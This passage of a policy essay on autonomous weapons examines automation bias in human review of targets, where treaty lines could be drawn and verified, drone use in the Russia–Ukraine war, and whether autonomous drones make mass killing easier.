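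Showing people the evidence without recommending an action may work better. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study in which pilots dealt with ice building up on their aircraft. Pilots given a computer's recommendation did better than those without one when it was right, and worse when it was wrong. The researchers advised designers to display the state of the aircraft instead of telling the pilot what to do, unless the aid was perfectly reliable. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations from the software can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or mentally demanding.

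*Delay* would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the symbol on the screen had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed the air-defence crew. A delay is much easier to justify when the target is a parked vehicle or a building, which will usually still be there ten minutes later. The system also has to hold fire by default during the delay. In April 2003, keeping the launchers on standby was supposed to provide a pause, but an order to prepare them was enough to end it.

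A delay does little good if the person spends it looking at the answer the machine has already given. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), as finding that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues supports this. About 200 people made decisions about food with an AI's help, and they followed fewer of its mistakes when they had to decide first, ask for the advice or wait for it than when the advice simply came with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that helped most, so soldiers under pressure might try to get round them.

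A second reviewer helps only by adding something the first one lacked. Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions and to miss problems it had not flagged. Ricks reports that military investigators found that two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60 percent of errors will together catch 84 percent, but they may still catch only 60 percent if both look at the same misleading track. It would be better to give the second reviewer different evidence, such as a fresh image or the flight schedule, and to hide the first reviewer's decision.

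The evidence is strongest for requiring people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's, although much of it comes from civilians doing unfamiliar tasks. This is practical for planned strikes, but it would remove some of the speed that makes the software attractive. It would not help a Phalanx crew that has five seconds to respond.

### Planting mistakes

An army could measure how often supervisors catch errors by putting known mistakes among the targets that its software proposes. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. In an exercise, trained operators would review real sensor images containing a few civilian vehicles labelled as military and some military vehicles that the software had missed. The operators would not know where the errors were, and nobody would fire a live weapon.

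The mistakes in the test would have to be rare, because operators who see errors in half the recommendations, as in the aircraft surveys, will learn to be suspicious, while an operator who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may not be. This requires a large test. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, operators must review 10,000 to get 100 chances to catch an error. Shifts should also be long enough for people to get bored, and the tests should continue for months to show whether skill declines.

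The testers should compare operators who see the recommendation first, operators who must judge the image first, and operators who get no recommendation. They should count the lawful targets each group rejected as well as the errors it caught, because an operator who rejects everything will catch every error. If operators who saw the recommendation first caught, say, 95 percent of the planted errors after months of accurate advice, having a person in the loop would be a substantial safeguard, but if they caught only 10 percent, the approval step would be close to a formality.

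Armies could also publish figures from real operations, such as how many recommendations people rejected and how many approved targets later proved to be civilian. A low rejection rate alone could mean either excellent software or inattentive reviewers. Planted errors would distinguish between the two without requiring an army to reveal where it strikes or how its software works.

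## Whether gradual development can be stopped at a line

An army can easily do without a human reviewer who almost never rejects a target. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that armies will remove people from the decision to strike in steps too small for anyone to oppose. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report on the arms industry by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, takes its title from the same fear.

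The argument has four premises:

1. Each step makes the next easier to justify. An army that lets software steer a drone for the last 300 metres has no obvious reason to refuse at a kilometre.
2. Supervision becomes a formality as software improves, so dropping it seems to change little.
3. A software update can turn a weapon that asks for approval into one that does not.
4. Once one side makes the change, its enemies copy it.

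A line can be drawn even when each step is small. Driving at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than driving at 50, but speed limits work because drivers know the number and the police can measure it. Stopping the development of autonomous weapons at a line depends on whether one step leads to the next and whether anyone could tell when an army had gone too far.

### Testing the premises

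Ship defences are evidence against the idea that each step justifies another. The Phalanx has fired automatically since 1980, and no navy has turned it into a weapon that hunts people. When its makers extended it to target helicopters and small boats, they gave operators a way to identify the target first. The US Navy also withdrew the version of the Tomahawk missile that searched for ships, and the Army put its Patriot launchers on standby after the first shootdown in 2003. Armed forces can therefore reverse a step, but the Army did so after killing allied airmen, and the deaths of enemy civilians might not have the same effect.

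Navies automated their guns because a missile leaves the crew only seconds to respond, which does not justify sending a drone after infantry. But governments use old weapons to justify new ones, as the United States does when it cites Aegis and the Phalanx in Geneva. Bode and Huelss, who study international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, expect gradual development to move people ever further from immediate decisions on force. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, practices that weaken human control can also change what states regard as appropriate. This plausibly explains how people come to accept a weapon, but it explains less well why armies want one.

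Moving from following a target to choosing one is also a distinct technical step, because it requires different software. A drone that can lock on from farther away is still following something a person chose. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* explains that the basic Molniya homes in on a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a truck or a tank.

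But many drones now carry that software to help their pilots. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* cites an expert on Ukraine's military who said that engineers can install one chip to recognise targets and another to fly the drone. Such a drone could complete an attack alone, and only a rule or a setting makes it wait for a person. Small Wars Journal points out that armies write rules for equipment when they buy it, but that an update a week later could greatly expand what it does. The premise about software is therefore the best supported of the four.

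An army does not always abolish supervision that has become a formality. If it distrusts its software, it has a reason to keep even a hurried reviewer. The pressure to abolish supervision comes when jamming cuts the link between the reviewer and the weapon. If reviewers have been approving 99 targets in 100, a commander may then see little point in giving up every strike to prevent the one they would have rejected.

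Rivals copy each other, though not always quickly. Several countries bought the Harpy, including China and India, yet it remained a specialised weapon for decades. Copying is faster in Ukraine, where CSIS found that an enemy could reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks. Both sides also face jamming. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov predicts that jamming will eventually cover all of Russia, so Ukraine's long-range drones will need a new way to navigate. Ukraine would need this even if Russia had never built a self-targeting drone.

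The argument does not need all four premises. If an army's links to its drones are jammed and the drones can already recognise vehicles, the army has both a motive and the means to stop requiring human approval for attacks, regardless of what earlier weapons did. The change could then be more sudden than the slope metaphor suggests.

### Restraint in Ukraine, and its limits

For some time, both armies made little use of drones that could attack on their own. The expert interviewed by GZERO Media in March 2025 said that Ukrainian forces did not let their drones attack alone because the software made too many mistakes. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely. He expected use to increase within 18 months.

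This is evidence that armies do not use every capability as soon as they have it. But an army that holds back because of a high error rate loses that reason once the error rate falls. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) in April that the aim was "not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield". That aim would allow full autonomy wherever it proves efficient. At the end of July, Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, reported Fedorov's account that in the Crimean tests Ukraine had carried out actual strikes with a drone that picks its own targets, but had not mass-produced it.

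Russia's V2U (B2U in some Ukrainian reports) shows how quickly a drone can lose human supervision. According to CSIS's study of Russia, the V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have had some contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or any other link. They carried a small Nvidia computer and, reportedly, a widely available object-recognition program. Removing the modem made the drone immune to jamming but made supervision impossible.

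CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled over a group of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. It treats this as a decision by the drones, which may be right, but V2Us recovered a month or two later still had modems, so an operator might have redirected the seven.

The Molniya matters more because Russia launches far more of them. CSIS puts its initial price at about $300 and reports roughly 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025, against about 400 of the far more expensive Lancet. Every mass-produced version had basic machine guidance. By the following summer, Ukrainian investigators were finding Molniyas with no antenna and with code for recognising targets. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), air defence officials say Russia had tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia against petrol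 pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

These cases strongly support the premises about software and rivalry, though much of the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials. They offer little support for the idea that earlier weapons made later ones easier to adopt. Russia removed the link because Ukraine was jamming it, and would have had the same reason to do so even if earlier weapons such as the Phalanx had never existed.

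### Defensive use only

One possible line would allow autonomous weapons only for defence. ICRAC (2018) proposed a strict version, in which a weapon must wait for a human decision if a person has time to react. It may fire by itself only when there is no other safe option, and it may never attack people. This version could permit the Phalanx and interceptor drones, but not the Harpy.

The word "defensive" can easily be extended to cover more targets. A military that lets an interceptor ram attack drones could next let it attack the trucks that launch them, and then any truck near a launch site. Each change protects the same soldiers. An air force could say that the Harpy defends its pilots. A sentry gun defends a border by shooting people, so ICRAC needed the separate rule about human targets.

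Outsiders can check this line fairly well when the weapon is a gun bolted to a ship, because it cannot go looking for targets. They cannot check it by inspecting a drone, since the same drone can guard a trench or hunt behind enemy lines. ICRAC thought that narrow, clearly defined exceptions would not be particularly hard to verify. That seems too optimistic for mobile weapons, whose waiting time can also be changed in their settings. It would help to name the permitted targets instead, such as incoming missiles, shells and uncrewed aircraft, because hitting a truck would then break the rule however the weapon's owner described the mission.

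### Objects but never people

The ICRC's line would let autonomous weapons attack tanks, radars and warships, but never people. It would permit the Harpy and anti-tank drones that search for their own targets. In its August paper, the ICRC warned that armies and armed groups might modify anti-personnel weapons or misuse them.

An army could cross this line by changing the list of objects its drones ignore. The standard version of YOLOv5, the program reportedly found in the V2U, already recognises 80 kinds of object, including people, cars and buses. An engineer who wanted a drone that attacks only tanks would have to retrain the program or tell it to ignore most of what it recognises. Changing that instruction later would take very little work.

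Finding "person" on the list would not prove a violation either. A careful army might want its anti-tank drone to recognise people so that it could break off an attack if a child walked past the target. Kramer reports that some experts want future weapons to have AI for this sort of reason, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Software for avoiding people and software for targeting them could use the same detector and differ only in what the drone does after a detection.

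The line could also move as armies add new kinds of vehicle to a drone's targets. If an army adds motorcycles, much of what the drone looks for will be the rider. The ICRC's further restriction to objects that are military by nature would prevent this, because civilians ride motorcycles too.

Investigators have a reasonable chance of catching violations if they recover the weapon's computer. In Zaporizhzhia they could read the code because Russia had not encrypted it. Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia copying it, and this would also stop an inspector from reading it. If the module is intact, investigators might still learn something by showing its camera pictures of soldiers, lorries and tanks and recording which ones it steers towards. But an army could load different software before the next flight.

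### Human approval of every strike

A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would permit ordinary terminal guidance and forbid the Harpy. It would also forbid the Phalanx in automatic mode, so any workable version of the rule needs an exception for defenses against incoming missiles.

This line can move even if the approval button stays. A person might approve an attack on a whole convoy instead of each lorry in it, and then on everything in a valley. On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said the draft still allowed a weapon to act autonomously within limits that a person had approved before the mission, and gave navigation and self-protection as examples. That is sensible for navigation, but if it applied to attacks, a person would approve the mission instead of each strike. In 2025 CSIS already expected that Ukraine could shift from approving each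 strike to higher-level supervision.

An outside investigator can sometimes prove that nobody approved a strike, but can rarely prove that somebody did. If a drone that searches for its own targets has no antenna or cable, nobody can have approved the target it found. If it has an antenna, an operator may have approved the strike, or the drone may have attacked without approval. Video is unlikely to show which happened, since experts can disagree even about whether a person was steering. Some reports credited the Lancet's improved software with strikes on fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that a person was probably steering to the end.

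### Limits on area and time

A rule that limited the search area and flight time could permit almost any target, provided the weapon stayed where its user had good information. An army could gradually get past these limits by adding ten minutes to each mission, or by launching the next drone as the last one reached its time limit.

A drone's hardware limits how far it can fly, and outsiders can check that limit. An engineer can estimate it from the battery in a wreck, for example. CSIS gives the electric V2U a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, and the petrol version more than 100. But a drone with a range of 60 kilometres can reach any point in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If the rule allowed a search area of 400 square kilometres, the drone could reach about 28 times as much, and only its software would keep it within the permitted area.

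A treaty could limit the size of the battery or fuel tank, which would be easy to inspect. But the rule would be crude, because a bigger battery has innocent uses. For example, Russian engineers removed the warhead from one version of the V2U to fit extra batteries, which turned it into a reconnaissance drone.

### Proof that a person decided

All four lines depend at some point on software, which is harder to inspect than the weapons covered by older treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with the intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned by an earlier treaty. Inspectors under that treaty could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and both governments could trust the physics. Two drones with different targeting software may be identical in weight, appearance and parts.

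Governments have tended to control hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains. Hardware controls will not work well for small drones. The Nvidia computer found in Zaporizhzhia costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it sells it to students and startups. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resellers do, according to Semafor. A drone can also use the same computer only for navigation.

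Records of human decisions are more promising. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records could help prove that people controlled an attack. One method would use a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes completely if anyone alters the file. It would work like this:

1. The operator's station records what the operator saw, what they approved and when.
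2. Soon after the strike, the army sends the hash to a treaty body but keeps the recording secret.
3. If someone questions the strike, the army hands over the recording.
4. The treaty body calculates the hash again. If it matches, nobody has edited the recording since the army sent the first hash.

The army would not have to reveal its source code. The recording would also show whether the operator had looked at the target for two minutes or two seconds. The method cannot detect a recording that somebody faked before sending the hash. An army could also send nothing after a strike it wanted to hide, so the treaty body would have to compare its records with wreckage. A wreck with no matching record would justify an investigation.

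Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would add routine inspections of factories, test sites and stockpiles, and rely on national intelligence to find any violation large enough to matter strategically. They conclude that no state would risk cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The war in Ukraine has made those benefits less hypothetical. Inspections also cannot prevent an army from complying for years and then loading new software onto thousands of drones on the first day of a war.

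Building the approval step into the hardware would therefore help. The circuit that sets off the warhead could be separate from the drone's main computer and work only after receiving a coded message from an operator. An army could still replace the circuit, but it would have to open every drone, and inspectors could look for the replacements. However, jamming the operator's message would protect any target that nobody had approved beforehand.

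### Lasers and mines

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) counts the bans on blinding lasers and landmines among the successes of arms control, and says that such agreements are more likely to succeed when they draw clear lines. No authority can force states to comply, so they comply mostly because other states do.

| | Blinding lasers, 1995 | Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Autonomous weapons that target people |
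|---|---|---|---|
| What decides whether a weapon is banned | Whether its makers designed it to blind people permanently | Whether its makers designed it for a person to set off | Under the ICRC's proposal, whether people can trigger it or match its target profile |
| What armies may keep | Rangefinders, target markers and lasers that dazzle | Anti-vehicle mines and charges that a soldier sets off | Weapons that search for military objects; drones whose pilots choose the target |
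| Military demand | Low | Substantial, but many armies accepted substitutes | Growing, because of jamming and a shortage of soldiers |
| Visible signs of a violation | Many people with the same eye injuries | Mines in the ground or in storage | A missing antenna; code, if investigators can read it |
| Formal checks | None | Annual reports, deadlines for destroying stocks and possible fact-finding missions | None agreed |

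The laser ban worked without inspections, even though a Chinese manufacturer had already offered a blinding laser for sale, because armies gave up very little. They could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and no army wanted its own troops blinded. The ban also depends on a laser's purpose, so it allows a rangefinder that blinds someone by accident. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let a maker sell a drone able to hunt people, as long as the maker had designed it for something else. The GGE's "capable of" test avoids that loophole, but it also covers many more weapons that armies want to keep.

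AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight at all. It warns that these agreements have nothing to slow their collapse when trust declines. The danger is greater when armies already use the weapon than when they never much wanted it.

The mine ban covered a weapon that armies wanted. Its members had to destroy their stocks, so nobody needed to find out how an army intended to use its mines. Together, the members destroyed more than 55 million mines. Such a ban would be hard to repeat with drones, because an army can delete a targeting program in front of an inspector and keep a copy.

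The mine treaty's treatment of the Claymore, a charge that sprays steel balls in one direction, is a closer parallel. The treaty permits a Claymore when a soldier sets it off and forbids it when a tripwire does. Some members altered their Claymores so that they would no longer work with a tripwire. This change is the mechanical equivalent of a warhead circuit that needs an operator's message, and it suggests that a line between two modes of one weapon can hold if governments build the restriction into the weapon.

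The mine treaty also became hard for some countries to keep. When five European countries near Russia decided to leave it, they had to give six months' notice and explain their reasons, so their neighbours could see this happening and argue about it. An army that loosened a limit on a drone's autonomy by changing its software would not have to tell anyone.

### Signs that a line is holding

The November 2026 review conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty, as Jurist reported, so for now any line depends mainly on what governments choose to do. A line is holding if armies keep to it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Promises are weak evidence of this, and so is good behaviour when an army has no reason to cross the line.

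Analysts can use jamming to test whether people really approve every strike. If they do, drones that lose their link before anyone has chosen a target should turn back or destroy themselves. Suppose 60 percent of an army's searching drones hit something when the link works. If 55 percent still do where jamming cuts the link before they reach the search area, software is probably choosing most of the targets. Analysts would have to leave out drones on fibre-optic cables and those whose pilots had already locked on to a target.

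Investigators could also use wreckage as a test. Each month, they could publish the share of recovered drones that had target-recognition software but no way to contact an operator. For the V2U, two batches a few months apart were enough to reveal the change. Investigators could also record whether a drone's software could attack people, and whether anyone had replaced the circuit that controls its warhead.

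An army's reaction to a violation would be just as informative. Its soldiers would have reason to take the rule seriously if it disciplined a unit for switching off the approval step, even after a successful attack. Other commanders would learn that the rule was optional if the army gave that unit more drones instead.

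## Whether autonomous weapons make mass killing easier

A commander who switches off the approval step no longer needs the people who gave approval. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this reduced need for people is the most dangerous thing about autonomous weapons. Campaigners at first worried mostly about accidents, such as a robot shooting a child holding a toy gun. Russell (2022) came to see that emphasis as a "strategic mistake", because it distracts from what people could do with these weapons deliberately.

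### Killing without an army

Stuart Russell says in an interview quoted in *Autonomous weapons are not just science fiction* (2017) that millions of guns "don't matter unless you have a million soldiers", because rifles need people to carry them. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he compares autonomous weapons to Google, which can handle twice as many searches by buying more computers. Computer scientists call such a system *scalable*. If nobody has to supervise each attack, the number of attacks depends on how many weapons someone can buy, and a small group could kill as many people as an army.

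With one pilot per drone, an attack by 10,000 small drones at once would take 10,000 pilots, roughly the strength of an army division. Training them all in Ukraine's five-week course would take nearly 1,000 person-years. If one person can launch 1,000 drones that find their own targets, ten people are enough. At $350 each, the price of a cheap FPV drone in Ukraine, the drones would cost $3.5 million, plus whatever the extra computers cost. A state could afford either the pilots or the autonomous drones, but a group of ten people could never supply 10,000 pilots.

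The saving in labor is smaller if the attackers can take their time. Five hundred pilots flying four missions a day could send 10,000 drones in five days. Autonomy therefore matters most for a single sudden attack that strikes before people can take shelter. The figure of ten also leaves out preparation. If each drone needed only 15 minutes of handling, preparing all 10,000 would take ten people more than six weeks of full-time work.

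Current demonstrations are far from one person per thousand weapons. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) describes a demonstration on a farm in Maryland, where an operator marked five points on the image of an old tank and pressed a button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves.

A handful of people can already kill a city's population with a nuclear bomb, but few groups can get one. Russell expects small autonomous weapons to become cheap. They could also spare buildings and kill only certain people. Their use could grow gradually, since a leader who would never order a nuclear strike might still order slightly more drones than the day before. Russell writes that a conflict could go from ten deaths to 100,000 "with no identifiable calamitous threshold being crossed".

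### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn wants governments to classify armed, fully autonomous drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. He defines a swarm as a group of drones that work together towards shared objectives. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he argues that a swarm can exceed any death toll used to define mass destruction, because its owner can keep adding drones. Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018.

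He also argues that large swarms cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. People cannot control thousands of drones individually, so the software would have to tell a rifle from a rake and notice who was injured. In the podcast with Russell, he adds that if one drone misidentifies something and shares the result, 10,000 others may act on it.

Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would bring them under two treaties that keep such weapons off the seabed and out of space. Kallenborn also suggests extending UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to pass laws keeping chemical, biological and nuclear weapons away from private groups. That would probably be the more useful change, since the worry about scale is greatest for groups with few people.

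Intel's display drones are weak evidence, because they followed routes planned by people and did not have to find anybody. The label "weapon of mass destruction" also seems too broad. Kallenborn accepts that warships are easier to identify than soldiers. He thinks an attack by 10,000 drones on civilians might justify military intervention, but an attack by two drones on a base probably would not. By his reasoning, an attack's size and target matter more than the type of weapon. He also thinks the available defences make swarms a poorer deterrent than nuclear weapons, according to The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction*.

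Kallenborn says swarms cannot discriminate, whereas Russell fears that they will discriminate too well. Both can be right, because an army that obeys the law needs far more accuracy than a murderer does. A careful commander would reject software that wrongly picks out one person in ten, but someone planning a massacre might accept it.

### The argument over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017, at a CCW meeting in Geneva, Russell showed "Slaughterbots", a film he had made with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In the film, a fictional executive demonstrates a tiny drone that can recognise a person's face and kill them. Unknown attackers then use such drones against members of the US Congress and university students. Millions of people watched the film, which Crowder (2017) called "hyper-realistic" and "deeply creepy".

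Scharre answered in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was good propaganda but a bad argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology was possible. His objections, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes at length, were about how governments and terrorists behave:

- He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- He thought governments could keep military-grade weapons out of terrorists' hands.
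- He doubted that terrorists could organise large coordinated attacks.
- He expected defences to work. The United States was already developing several, and he said chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

Scharre also thought it was too late to keep cruder weapons from terrorists, since anyone can buy a hobby drone.

Russell, Aguirre and colleagues (2018), in *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, replied that factories were already mass-producing the Switchblade, a small American loitering munition for use against people. They expected production to rise dramatically once one operator could launch thousands. They were also sceptical about defences, noting that Britain had a strong motive to stop German bombers during the Blitz, yet after 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective. They added that the Islamic State group's 2015 budget of about $2 billion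 could have bought millions of small drones if a black market had existed.

Kallenborn offers some support for Scharre's doubts about terrorists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had about a billion dollars and still failed to make biological weapons. One member fell into a vat of what the cult believed was botulinum toxin and was unharmed. Russell answered that no companies sell biological weapons, while several already sell autonomous ones. His reply is good on supply, but buying a weapon is only part of organising a large attack.

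Scharre closed the exchange in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), shortly after armed groups sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted more such attacks, including larger and more autonomous ones, but none large enough to justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction. In CNAS (2018), a summary by his think tank, he says the two sides agree about what is technically feasible but disagree about how people and institutions will react.

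### What has happened since

Governments have mass-produced small attack drones, by the million in Ukraine's case, but mostly to attack soldiers and vehicles. The boom came while nearly every drone still had a pilot, although Russell and colleagues had expected autonomy to cause it. No government is known to have built a swarm for massacring civilians. A sceptic replying to *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* observed that three years after the film nobody seemed to be developing its drones publicly, and took this as a sign that they were not as easy to make or as useful as the film made them look.

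Self-targeting drones have arrived since then, much sooner than the 25 or 30 years a Russian ambassador predicted in reply to Russell in 2017. The best-documented deaths from them are the three in Zaporizhzhia, and even there it is disputable how much of the decision was automated.

Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields on 1 June 2025 is the nearest thing to a test of what small drones can do in one coordinated strike. Ukrainian agents smuggled 117 drones into Russia and launched them close to the bases, and Russian air defences failed to stop them. Ukraine counts 41 aircraft destroyed or damaged and Russia admits to 11, according to TechRadar's *One year ago, Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* (2026), while the Washington think tank CEPA cites open-source estimates of at least 22. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the price of each drone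 at $600 to $1,000, so the 117 drones cost about $100,000 in total.

That supports Russell on cost and defences. But Ukraine did not need fewer pilots, whatever part software played in the flying. In the President of Ukraine's *A Brilliant Operation Was Carried Out on Enemy Territory* (2025), Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation used 117 drones "with a corresponding number of drone operators" and took more than a year and a half to prepare. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that software took over if a drone's signal failed, whereas CEPA found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach.

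With fully autonomous drones, Operation Spiderweb might have needed only a few people during the attack itself, but it would still have needed the 18 months of preparation, the smuggling and the secrecy. Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025) reports that each operative knew only their own part of the work. Most terrorist groups lack a professional intelligence service's ability to organise such an operation. The targets were also large aircraft parked in known places, which are much easier to find than people who can run indoors.

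Armed groups have taken up drones quickly. The Islamic State group used more than 300 in one month during the battle of Mosul. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali attacking Russian fighters with first-person-view (FPV) drones. Armed drones were key to four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026). An armed group in Nigeria now makes its own drones, ABC News reports in *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026). Horowitz, quoted by GPS World, concludes that cheap precision strikes are available to "almost any state or militant group".

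Both sides of the 2017 argument expected this. The attacks show that armed groups can get drones and use several together, so Scharre's doubts about their ability to coordinate now look weaker. But the known attacks were against soldiers, and each used dozens of drones at most. No armed group is known to have launched thousands of drones at once, with or without pilots.

Air defences are far better than they were during the Blitz. Russia launched 6,421 long-range drones at Ukraine in November 2026, and Ukraine brought down 5,284 of them, or 82 percent, according to *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026). That figure probably overstates how well the defences work, because Russia also sends decoys, and the December 2025 estimate for strike drones alone implied a lower rate.

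The comparison with the Blitz was therefore too gloomy, but a high interception rate does not end the danger. If defenders stopped 82 percent of 10,000 drones, 1,800 would get through. Ukraine also has a national warning system and years of practice, which a city at peace lacks. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars*, finds that drones have given armed groups an advantage over African governments, which need several layers of defence. Russell, asked in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* whether anything would stop a swarm of millions, said, "I feel like we don't want to find out." The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver wants publicly funded research on defences for ordinary places, because governments cannot put secret military equipment in the back of police cars.

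So far Scharre has been right that nobody has used drones to kill on that scale, and Russell and colleagues have been right about supply and price. There is little evidence about fully autonomous swarms, because hardly anyone has used one.

### Soldiers who refuse

Human Rights Watch told Russell in 2013 that robots would lack human compassion, which it called "an important check on the killing of civilians". In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar similarly argued that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, whom AI could replace.

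In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army found other commanders and killed at least hundreds of people.

Individual soldiers seldom refuse to take part in mass killing. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews at Józefów in Poland in 1942. The commander told his men they could opt out, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 did at first. Browning estimated that at most a fifth of those assigned to the firing squads eventually avoided shooting.

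The need to recruit killers may be a bigger obstacle to mass killing than the conscience of any one of them. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, in which 500,000 to 800,000 people died, or between two and five victims for each perpetrator. The organisers overcame this obstacle, but doing so took propaganda, meetings and orders that outsiders could notice. A regime with enough autonomous weapons could skip most of this.

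The best objection is that software such as Arkin's ethical governor can block orders for mass killing more consistently than soldiers refuse them. This would be an improvement if the commander could not change the software. A ruler planning a massacre or a coup would try to control whoever writes the updates, so the protection depends on requiring several institutions to agree to any change.

It is hard to say how much refusal matters overall, since a leader who drops a plan for a massacre because the army seems unreliable may leave no record of it. The evidence that refusal matters is stronger for coups, where a few units can decide the outcome, than for massacres, where organisers have often found enough willing people. Present-day drones would be of limited use in a coup, since people still have to occupy ministries and get officials to obey.

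### Choosing victims by appearance or data

Russell warns that a swarm could kill all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in an ethnic or religious group. In the 2021 podcast, he says STM's advertising for the Kargu drone mentioned recognising faces and tracking people. The ICRC is concerned that criminals and terrorists could obtain anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

History gives good reason to think that records help persecutors. Rwandan identity cards stated whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and militias checked them at roadblocks. In the Second World War the Germans and their collaborators killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, which had an unusually complete population register, but about a quarter of those in France. Historians also attribute this difference to other causes, such as how each country was governed under occupation.

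These cases also support the best objection, because the killers needed no AI. A government that already has a list of names and addresses can send police. Autonomous weapons would help the killers most where they cannot reach their victims on foot, or where the police might warn the victims.

Selecting people by appearance is also much less accurate than the warnings suggest. In a city of a million people where 5 percent belong to a minority, software that classified 90 percent of each group correctly would select 45,000 members of the minority and 95,000 other people, so about two-thirds of those selected would be from outside the minority. A regime that depended on the majority's support could hardly use such a weapon, though a terrorist might. Accurate records would reduce these errors, so protecting personal data is at least as important here as limiting the weapons.

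There is no good evidence yet that anyone has used autonomous weapons to kill members of an ethnic or religious group. Israel's reported use of Lavender shows that an army can generate thousands of names from data, but people carried out the strikes. Police are also adopting drones. Militarnyi's *Albanian Police Use Drones to Disperse Anti-Government Protests* (2026) reports that officers used them to drop tear gas on demonstrators on 28 November. That is a reason to worry about drones and repression, but tear gas affects everyone in the crowd and does not single out an ethnic or religious group.

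### Wars with fewer soldiers at risk

Leaders may go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers will die. American law requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011, the Obama administration told Congress in writing that its air and drone strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops or casualties. The lower risk to American soldiers therefore weakened a legal check on continuing the war.

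But unmanned aircraft can also make it easier to stay at peace. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, Trump would have been under much more pressure to go ahead.

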